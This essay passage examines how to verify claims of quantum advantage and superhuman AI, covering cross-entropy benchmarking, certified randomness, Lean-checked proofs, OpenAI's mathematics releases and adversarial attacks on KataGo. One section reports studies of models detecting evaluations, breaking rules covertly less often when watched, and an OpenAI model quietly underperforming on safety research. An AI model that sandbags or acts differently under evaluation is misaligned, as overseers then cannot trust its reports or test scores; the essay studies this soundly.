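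The customer sent circuits to Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1 machine and asked for one string from each. The circuits were generated from a secret seed, so Quantinuum could not prepare for them. The strings had to come back in an average of at most 2.2 seconds per circuit. The team then scored a random sample of the strings, and the sample had to reach a cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB) score of at least 0.3.

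The machine returned 30,010 valid strings in an average of 2.154 seconds each. Simulating a single circuit exactly would have taken Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, about 100 seconds. The team scored 1,522 of the strings on Frontier and three other supercomputers and obtained an XEB of 0.32. On Frontier alone, at 100 seconds each, scoring this sample would have taken about 42 hours, and scoring all 30,010 strings about five weeks. A sample was enough because the company didn't know which strings the team would check.

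Without a deadline, a random circuit hard enough to defeat a simulator is also too hard to check. The deadline solves this problem because the verifier can take days to check circuits that a cheat has to simulate in seconds. A company with a supercomputer like Frontier could have reached a fidelity of 0.3 by spending about 30 seconds on each circuit, but in 2.2 seconds it could reach only about 0.02.

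The deadline also limits the damage from later discoveries, such as the better methods that overturned Google's estimate of 10,000 years. A method discovered next year cannot help a server that had to answer last year, so it would undermine an old certificate only if the server's owner had already known it in secret.

The certificate covers much less than the raw output because a cheat might use a perfect quantum computer for only some of the circuits and simulate the rest badly. Assuming a cheat with four times Frontier's computing power, and accepting a one-in-a-million chance of error, the team could certify that at least 1,297 of the strings came from a quantum computer. That gave 71,313 bits of randomness out of about 1.7 million bits received. If the cheat had six times Frontier's power, the same data would certify almost nothing.

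The proof also covers only cheaters who either run a circuit honestly or simulate it by the best known methods. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues assume that no practical shortcut can spoof XEB on these circuits. They argue that faster exact simulation would help both sides, since the verifier could use it too, but they acknowledge that better approximate simulation might help the cheater more. The verifier would then have to find circuits that resist such simulation.

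### A ceiling that needs no assumption about hardness

In complement sampling, there is a proven limit on how well classical players can do. *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality* (Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) turns the task into a game. A referee secretly divides all n-bit strings into two equal halves. The player receives a quantum state in which all strings in one half have the same amplitude and all strings in the other have zero amplitude. To win the round, the player must return a string from the half whose strings have zero amplitude.

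A classical player can only measure the state, which gives one string from the first half, and then return a different string. With two bits, two of the three other strings win. The chance of winning falls towards 50% as the number of bits grows.

No amount of computing power can improve on this. The referee divides the strings by picking some secret positions at random and separating strings with an even number of 1s there from those with an odd number. A classical player's one measurement gives a random string, which reveals nothing about the secret positions. Any other string the player returns is in the opposite half if the two strings differ in an odd number of the secret positions. Whichever string that is, this holds for 2^(n−1) of the 2^n − 1 possible choices of positions. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the average score is therefore at most 1/(2^n − 1).

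A quantum player can win every time by reflecting each amplitude about the average. Suppose n is 2 and the state contains 00 and 11, each with an amplitude of 0.71. The other two strings have amplitudes of 0, so the average is about 0.35. Reflection changes 0.71 to 0 and 0 to 0.71, so the state now contains only 01 and 10. The player measures it and returns the resulting string, which the referee checks by counting the 1s in the secret positions.

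Benedetti and colleagues played the game on Quantinuum's H2 machines with strings of up to 37 bits, which took 55 qubits. They played 200 rounds at each size except the largest, where they played 1,000, and used half of the rounds to check the referee's states. The results exceeded the classical limit at every size. At 37 bits, a classical player would do as well by luck about one time in 400.

The ratio of the quantum score to the classical limit grew as the game got harder, mainly because the limit shrinks. Starr (2026), in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*, reports this as a widening gap. A machine that scored 0.5 at both sizes would score about 500 times the limit with 10 bits and 69 billion times the limit with 37. The quantum computer's actual scores tended to fall as the circuits grew, because of noise.

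In *Provable and Verifiable Quantum Advantage in Sample Complexity*, Benedetti, Buhrman and Weggemans (2025) point out that the theorem's quantum advantage disappears if both players receive ordinary strings instead of quantum states. A quantum player wins by manipulating the state before measuring it, so a good score shows that the machine can keep a superposition intact and operate on it. The game doesn't involve a hard calculation, since a classical computer that knew the secret positions could win every round.

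The verifier also has to trust the device that prepares the states. If the referee's and player's devices are both untrusted, they can collude and get a perfect score without a quantum computer. In the experiment, both devices were on the same chip. Benedetti and colleagues say future versions should use separate computers with a quantum link between them. Someone who can only exchange ordinary messages with a distant machine cannot use this test.

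### What a successful cheat would imply

None of these tests rules out cheating absolutely. Their designers proved that a successful cheat would imply something that people can investigate separately:

| Test | Largest run described here | If a cheat can pass reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor test | 11 qubits | A classical computer can solve learning with errors |
| Mahadev's protocol | 8-qubit processor, simplified version | A quantum computer can solve learning with errors |
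| Certified randomness | 56 qubits | The cheat has more computing power, a better simulation method or a strategy that the proof leaves out |
| Complement sampling | 55 qubits | The referee's device leaked the secret or sent the wrong state |

These proofs require the verifier to define exactly what counts as passing before the run, and to use challenges that the prover cannot predict. A prover who knew that the verifier would ask only for inputs could pass every round of the trapdoor test with ordinary arithmetic, and a server that received its circuits a month early could simulate them in that time.

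Aaronson and Gunn's proof about XEB has the same form, but its assumption was new and soon came into doubt. Learning with errors is a better foundation because it dates from 2005 and cryptographers have had strong reasons to attack it. The best attacks that Brakerski and colleagues knew of, classical or quantum, took time that grew exponentially with the size of the problem, but nobody has proved that there is no fast method. Factoring also seemed safe from every kind of computer until Peter Shor found a fast quantum method in the 1990s.

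Whoever finds such a method may also keep it secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 with weaknesses their models had found in cryptography now in use. A verifier who relies on a hard problem therefore assumes that the prover has no private solution, not just that nobody has published one.

The trapdoor tests run so far have all used functions small enough for a cheat to have broken by trial and error. Hangleiter lists a goal for future machines with about 100 error-corrected qubits: demonstrating a quantum advantage that a classical verifier can check even if the prover tries to cheat. Hangleiter says that designing suitable cryptography for these machines is still an open problem.

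## When is indirect evidence enough, and does that reasoning carry over to AI?

The cryptographic tests need better machines than anyone has built, so the evidence for the largest random circuit experiments is still indirect. Hangleiter argues that this evidence is enough and that physicists have already achieved quantum advantage. Fewer than half the people in his informal poll agreed, though he had expected nearly everyone to. Many had dismissed the idea of quantum advantage when Pan and colleagues simulated Google's 2019 circuits, and had not kept up with the larger experiments that followed.

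### The kind of evidence physicists accept

Hangleiter relies partly on the agreement between different extrapolations of the XEB and partly on the teams' thorough noise measurements. The teams measured the error rates of single gates, then of many gates running at once, then of larger circuits. They can use these rates to predict how a big circuit will score. A large discrepancy would mean that something unexpected happens at scale, but Hangleiter knows of none.

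The strings alone cannot show that an experiment prepared the intended quantum state, so accepting that claim still requires trust in the experimenters. For a typical random circuit, some quantum state matches the intended one with a fidelity of about 0.79 but gives uniformly random strings under the usual measurement. Someone who tossed coins could claim to have measured that state. A different measurement of the same state would expose the fraud, but the experiments measured each circuit's output in only one way. Hangleiter is confident that other measurements would have worked too, because switching between them takes only single-qubit gates, which were far more accurate than two-qubit gates, and the teams saw no sign of noise that depended on what came later in the circuit. One recent experiment chose the measurement after preparing the state.

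Hangleiter compares the evidence for quantum advantage with the evidence for the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. In both of those discoveries, physicists could see the signal only after selecting data, modelling their instruments and allowing for known sources of noise. He thinks that anyone who believes in them should probably believe in quantum advantage. The methods are comparable, but the quantum evidence is weaker in one respect. Two separate detectors found the Higgs boson and two distant observatories recorded the first gravitational wave, whereas in random circuit sampling a second machine can't confirm the first one's strings.

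Hangleiter also compares quantum advantage to the Bell tests of the 1980s. The physicist John Bell worked out how strongly measurements on two separated particles could agree if each particle carried its results with it and neither could influence the other. Alain Aspect and others found stronger agreement, as quantum mechanics predicts. Their detectors missed most of the particles, so a sceptic could suppose that the missing ones would have changed the result. Few physicists believed this, and later experiments ruled it out. Hangleiter thinks quantum advantage is now where the Bell tests were in the 1980s. Its remaining loopholes are that the experiments can't keep growing indefinitely without error correction, and that nobody can verify the results if the operator might be dishonest.

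### Is the argument circular?

Hagar objects that experimenters show that a quantum computer works on circuits that classical computers can simulate, claim an advantage on circuits too hard to simulate, and assume that the error rates are the same for both. In the comments on Aaronson's July 2026 blog post, he called this circular. He argued that a machine is beyond classical simulation only if its noise is low enough, but the evidence for low noise is a cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB) score extrapolated using a model of that same noise.

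Aaronson replied that nobody has to wait for a direct test when a well-tested theory strongly predicts the result. His example was the World Health Organization's statement in January 2020 that there was no evidence of COVID spreading from person to person. He argued that people already understood enough about the disease to expect such spread, even without a confirmed instance. He also pointed out that if useful quantum speedups were impossible, there would have to be an efficient classical way to simulate every realistic quantum system, and he wants sceptics to explain how it would work.

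Hagar answered that he doubts the assumptions about noise, not quantum mechanics. Theorems show that large quantum computers can be reliable if errors at different places and times are nearly independent, but quantum mechanics doesn't guarantee that they are. He cited measurements by Oda and others on superconducting qubits, in which the predictions of a model that allowed for noise correlated over time were seven times better than those of the usual independent-noise models.

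Hagar is right that this is an assumption about hardware. Aaronson's reply defends quantum computing in general better than it defends any particular score, because no theory can establish what fidelity a given chip achieved on a given day. But an extrapolation predicts a number that a better classical method may later show to be wrong, so it isn't circular just because nobody can check it yet. Liu and colleagues ran such a test on Google's 2019 strings, and Google's estimate could have failed but passed. That supports the method, though one success on the smallest of these experiments is limited support for the larger ones.

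### Checks built into the computation

IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, published on 30 July 2026, concedes part of Hagar's point. It says noise may behave differently in circuits too complex to check, so results from simpler circuits don't fully validate the complex ones. IBM and the University of Chicago therefore designed an experiment in which the simple and complex circuits are almost the same.

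Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, call the method doped Clifford sampling. In the revised version of the experiment, with 64 qubits and 73 layers of two-qubit gates, it worked as follows:

1. The team began with a random circuit of the easily simulated Clifford type. The correct final state has a long list of known properties, and a perfect machine would confirm each of them every time. The team measured 80 of these, chosen at random, and their average gave the fidelity.
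2. Twelve extra qubits checked for errors along the way. The team threw out every run in which a check failed and kept about one run in 2,600. The runs it kept had a fidelity of 0.38, which was 131 times the fidelity without checks.
3. The team then added 314 T gates, each of which rotates a qubit by an eighth of a turn. Enough T gates can make a Clifford circuit very hard to simulate. The team put them only where they could not trigger any of the checks, so the checks still caught the same errors.
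4. An error that did no harm in the easy circuit might do harm once the T gates were there. Simulations of the noise put the resulting loss of fidelity at about 0.01 at most. After subtracting this and a margin for statistical error, the team concluded with 95% confidence that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349.

The two circuits use the same qubits and the same two-qubit gates. IBM's hardware performs a T gate by adjusting the timing of later operations, which adds practically no noise. The team interleaved runs of the different circuits over five hours so that any drift would affect them equally, and the checks failed about as often with the T gates as without them. The bound still depends on trusting the experimenter and on assuming that errors act like random flips of the qubits, though the errors may be strong, uneven and correlated. But a verifier who accepts these conditions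 has to extrapolate much less than with Google's circuits.

IBM's claim of advantage did not last. The first version of the experiment had 70 qubits in a line. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, showed that a classical computer could simulate the circuit from one end of the line to the other instead of forwards in time. This required storing only about 34 billion numbers, which fit on eight GPUs. The T gates, which were supposed to make the circuit hard to simulate, made no difference to the computing resources needed. On 256 GPUs, the researchers calculated the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37 minutes. They estimated that producing equally good strings would take about 11 minutes, compared with 16 minutes on the quantum computer.

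IBM's team responded by joining the ends of the line into a ring, which put the revised circuit beyond this method. Manabe, Gu and Pan became co-authors of the revised paper. In November, however, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, reported sampling the ring on eight GPUs in about the same time as the quantum computer, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. The built-in checks helped make this possible. A T gate can go only where the checks would miss a certain kind of error, and good checks miss very little in the early part of the circuit. As a result, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten layers, where they add little to the computation needed for simulation.

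Within a week of that classical result, IBM's team posted a third design with 35 T gates in the first half of the circuit. This design is beyond Qiu and colleagues' methods, but it has seven checks instead of twelve and a much lower certified fidelity.

| | First design (July 2026) | Revised design (September 2026) | Third design (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits, excluding checks | 70 | 64 | 64 |
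| Certified fidelity | At least 0.284 | At least 0.349 | At least 0.162 |
| Score calculated later from ideal probabilities | 0.350 | 0.390 | Not yet calculated |
| Classical sampling | About 11 minutes on 256 GPUs (estimate) | 14 minutes on 8 GPUs | Beyond the methods tried |

Qiu and colleagues do not think good checks always make a circuit easier to simulate. They found exceptions to every simple rule of that kind, and they consider it an open question whether a circuit can have both many early T gates and a strong certificate.

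The simulations also let others test IBM's bounds. In both designs simulated so far, the quantum computer's strings scored above the certified minimum. The comparison is loose, because XEB can overstate fidelity. Still, as with Google's 2019 experiment, the evidence that the machine had worked held up, while the claim that no classical computer could match it failed. Built-in checks can support only the claim that the machine worked correctly, because they don't test what a better classical method could do.

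### An answer that a second machine can repeat

The result of Google's Quantum Echoes experiment can be confirmed independently, unlike that of random circuit sampling. The experiment measures how a disturbance spreads and expresses it as a single number, called an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC). In the hardest version to simulate, the machine runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit and runs the circuit backwards. It then acts on a distant qubit, repeats the forwards-and-backwards sequence, and measures the distant qubit. If the disturbance has not reached that qubit, the two sequences cancel and the result is always the same. Otherwise the result varies from run to run, and the average over many runs gives the OTOC. Without noise, about 10,000 runs would determine it to within roughly 0.01. Any other good quantum computer running the same circuit should get the same number.

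Such agreement would mean little if nearly all circuits had the same OTOC, because a machine could then report the usual value without running the circuit. Mele, Mele and colleagues proved in *Towards verifiable quantum advantage with random circuits* (2026) that the values still differ between circuits at suitable depths. The differences shrink as the number of qubits grows, but slowly enough for a quantum computer to detect them with a feasible number of runs. Two machines might also agree because they have the same fault. Errors in a superconducting chip and a trapped-ion computer have different causes, so agreement between the two would be better confirmation than agreement between two copies of the same chip.

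Laboratory measurements could also provide a check. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), which reports the Google experiment, says that a practical advantage must yield useful information about a quantum system. As Kshetrimayum and colleagues describe, Google's team measured OTOCs for a range of trial values of an unknown parameter and concluded that this could reveal the true value. If the system were a real material instead of a simulated one, a measurement of it could show whether the quantum computer's predictions were right.

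None of this establishes that the task is hard for classical computers. According to *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026), the method that undermined IBM's 2023 claim doesn't work here, but Mele and colleagues still describe classical hardness as an open question.

### How an AI differs from a quantum computer

A circuit that is hard to check need not be hard for a quantum computer to run. IBM's easy and hard circuits were about equally demanding for the quantum computer, as were Google's patch and full circuits. In both cases, one circuit was much harder than the other only for a classical computer, so a good result on the easy circuit was evidence about the hard one. With AI, the tasks that people can't check are often harder for the AI too. If a model answers 95% of undergraduate physics questions correctly, we can't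 infer how often it would be right about unsolved problems. Researchers have tested how well models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones, but only on hard tasks with known answers.

AI also has no theory comparable to quantum mechanics. The nearest equivalents are scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models that relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But particular abilities were harder to predict. On a reasoning test called hindsight neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A scaling law summarises results in the range where researchers fitted it, and no deeper theory explains how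 far beyond that range it should hold.

Physicists predict a quantum circuit's fidelity by multiplying the success rates of its parts, and one could try to predict an AI's success the same way. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time, it should complete the task without error about 37% of the time. But this assumes that errors are independent and that every error ruins the result. A model will do better than predicted if it corrects its mistakes, and worse if it misunderstands difficult problems from the start. An unsolved problem may also require a kind of step for which nobody has measured the model's success rate. The calculation can't use the model's billions of parameters in place of steps, because individual parameters have no error rates.

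Unlike qubits, AI models may behave differently when their results will be scored. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were being evaluated. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

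An AI that deliberately underperforms can do at least as well as it scored, so underperformance weakens any claim that a model lacks an ability but does not in itself weaken a claim that one is superhuman. It also makes it harder to infer the quality of uncheckable work from checkable work. If a model performs at its best only when a task seems likely to be graded, its test scores will overstate the quality of its other work. IBM could compare its easy and hard circuits by counting how often the checks failed in each. An AI developer could mix gradable and ungradable tasks and look for differences in how the model approaches them, but a capable model might be able to tell them apart.

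### Regular trends without a theory

The best reply to these doubts is that scientists often rely on regularities they can't explain, and AI progress has been quite regular. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The formula also fitted wavelengths he had not used to find it, so physicists had good reason to trust it long before Niels Bohr explained it in 1913.

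Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best AI of each year could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, so researchers can often roughly predict a model's score on a new test. If a model has kept to such trends at every level of difficulty that people can check, it would be odd to assume that its ability ends exactly at the hardest of those levels.

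This is a reasonable argument for extrapolating a short way. Google's step from 38 qubits to 53 was similar, although Google also had gate-by-gate predictions that pointed to the same result. But trends in benchmark scores describe averages, so even a well-founded forecast that a model will solve half of a set of open problems would not show which of its answers are correct. The measurements also stop at about the point where they would be most useful. Kwa and colleagues define a task's length by how long it takes a person, so a task that no person can complete has no length on their scale.

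## Which superhuman AI results can be checked by those who could not produce them?

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. The question stayed open for almost two centuries. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer search for exceptions, and it found one:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, since both sides equal 61,917,364,224. As with factoring, the answer is hard to find but easy to check. Answers like this make it easier to certify an AI's ability, provided that the developer doesn't withhold them for security reasons.

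The research group Epoch AI has built a test from problems like this. Professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the open problems in its *FrontierMath*, but a program can check any proposed solution. Unlike the planted problems discussed earlier, these have no answer key and contain no built-in secret that a solver might extract.

Most theorems don't have a one-line check. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest way to pack equal spheres. The referees worked on the proof for years and reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and many collaborators then spent more than a decade rewriting the proof so that a computer could check every step.

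### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software such as Lean.

In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. For example, to prove that every multiple of 4 is even, the author has to supply, for any number 4k, a number whose double is 4k. If the author supplies 2k, Lean confirms that 2 × 2k equals 4k and accepts the proof, but it would reject 3k. A long proof contains a great many steps like this. Lean checks them by the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote them, and regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

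Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust a few things, including the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. In the talk *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the language's chief architect, emphasises that the kernel is small and that other programs can check an exported proof independently. This matters because the kernel can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, mentions a recent "soundness bug", a fault that can let a false proof through. A false proof that exploited such a bug would probably fail in a separately written checker.

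The axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, also need checking. Most Lean mathematics uses only three, but an author can add more, including the conjecture that the proof is supposed to establish. An author can also write "sorry", which tells Lean to skip a gap for now. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof of each result. The technology company noze examined the code and reported in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that the ten main files contain no added axioms and no "sorry". It also found no use of a command that hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

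Checking a proof is easy only compared with finding it. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. Xena's author tried to check it on an ordinary machine, which ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Some mathematicians find this kind of assurance unsatisfying. Benjamin Friedman says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he does not know they are true until he has studied the proofs himself. He is right that a Lean certificate doesn't give its reader any understanding. But certifying an ability requires only a good reason to believe the answer is correct, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check.

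### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but it can't determine whether that statement is the one people have in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is that when n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0.

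Nobody could prove this version, but a beginner could disprove it:

- **Claim:** the statement called "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false.
- **Proof:** let a, b and c be 0 and let n be 3. Then 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would accept this proof, with no gaps and no extra axioms. A company could announce that its AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem and that Lean had checked the proof. The proof would be valid, but it would not be about Fermat's theorem. A mistaken definition can also make a hard theorem trivial. If it requires properties that no object can have, every statement about all such objects is technically true and easy to prove.

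A person therefore has to read the statement, which is sometimes easy. In one of OpenAI's results, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the Lean statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for error.

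Other statements are much longer. Xena reports that just stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of the standard library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

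Xena considers the proof's existence the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. A slip in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. This argument is sensible for a theorem that gives a complete list, but it does not rule out a slip that makes a theorem weaker and easier to prove.

Even when a Lean proof establishes the right statement, it may not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They say the Lean proof does not match the written one. They also prove that translating mathematical prose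 faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

That theorem covers every possible text, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one short statement. A mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof is also less serious than a mismatch between their statements. If Lean has proved the right statement, the theorem is true even if the written argument has a hole. The mismatch matters more to people who want to learn the argument from the paper or reuse part of it.

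A certificate may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof does not cover.

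### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

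OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. None of the three came with Lean code, which would have exposed the error if it had covered the faulty step. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics.

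About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena looked at 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything. In November Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but nobody had yet done them systematically.

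The release is unusually informative because OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000, so the 372 problems on which the model made progress are about 9% of the total. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

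One correct proof of a hard open problem shows that a system can produce such a proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such a result an "existence proof" and says it leaves several questions open, including how often the system succeeds. At a 9% success rate, a mathematician who gave the system eleven similar problems should expect progress on about one.

People had solved none of these 4,000 problems before, so the model's 91% failure rate doesn't show that it is worse than people. But the comparison also depends on how hard people had tried. Specialists had worked on some of the problems for decades without success, while others may have had only a few hours of attention.

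For a user who can check the answers, a low success rate mainly wastes computing time. A user who can't check them needs to know how often the model is right when it presents a proof as correct. The 9% figure doesn't measure this, because on the other 3,600 or so problems the model may have admitted failure or produced convincing but incorrect proofs. The three withdrawals don't measure it either, because they include only the errors that somebody had found by the next day.

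### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used its quantum version for decades without knowing whether it was well defined. A committee of five outside experts checked whether the theorem proved in Lean was the right one.

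In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". On 3 November they said they were comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November they reported that the first formal theorem had been "a bit too weak". It did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

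The committee could answer that question without being able to find the proof. It still needed five experts in the field, because only someone who knows what makes a theory Yang–Mills theory could have noticed that the first theorem was too weak. This kind of check would not work in a field where nobody has that knowledge.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. This affects how much evidence the proof provides of the AI's ability, but not whether the theorem is true. A system that completes a construction people had nearly finished has shown less ability than one that starts from nothing. Lean checks only the finished proof, so it can't determine how much of it came from the literature.

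### Correct answers that were not new

OpenAI had already got into trouble over this question a year earlier. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on the website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5's answers were correct, but it had found them in existing papers by searching the literature. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash, after which Weil deleted the post.

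A proof checker would not have prevented the mistake, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new. The claim that nobody has solved a problem is about the human baseline, and no search can fully confirm it because one forgotten paper can refute it. People also make this mistake on their own. De Moura's talk mentions Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write a Lean proof. They also discovered that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

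AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. According to a timeline published by Lean, Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that its AlphaProof Nexus system had solved nine of them autonomously. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that prominent mathematicians verified the proof in a companion paper and considered it a genuinely new breakthrough. Their view that it was new is credible because the problem is one of the most discussed in its area, so specialists would have been unlikely to miss a published solution.

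### Winning against everyone tested

Contests can certify superhuman play without an expert judge, as they did for chess programs. Rating systems such as Elo, which chess and Go players use, combine the results of many games into one number. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one lost. If strength lies on a single scale, as these predictions assume, a program that beats the best human should also beat anyone that human can beat.

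Go is an exception. KataGo, a freely available program, is far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The final version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the second program. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

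KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

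Despite these defeats, KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and its rating still predicts its results against opponents like those it has met. The rating is much less reliable for predicting results against an opponent who can study the program and search for a weakness. The developers of a superhuman negotiator or a system that guards a computer network would need to test it against such opponents too, because thousands of victories over ordinary ones would not reveal whether it had a weakness like KataGo's.

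### Waiting for events

Outsiders can also check forecasts, but only after a delay. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

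This score is harder to fake than the cross-entropy score, which rewards a machine for returning only the most likely strings. If events of some type happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who honestly says 80% averages 0.16 on them, while one who always says 100% averages 0.20, which is worse. But the score must be averaged over many questions, because a single surprise doesn't show that an 80% forecast was wrong.

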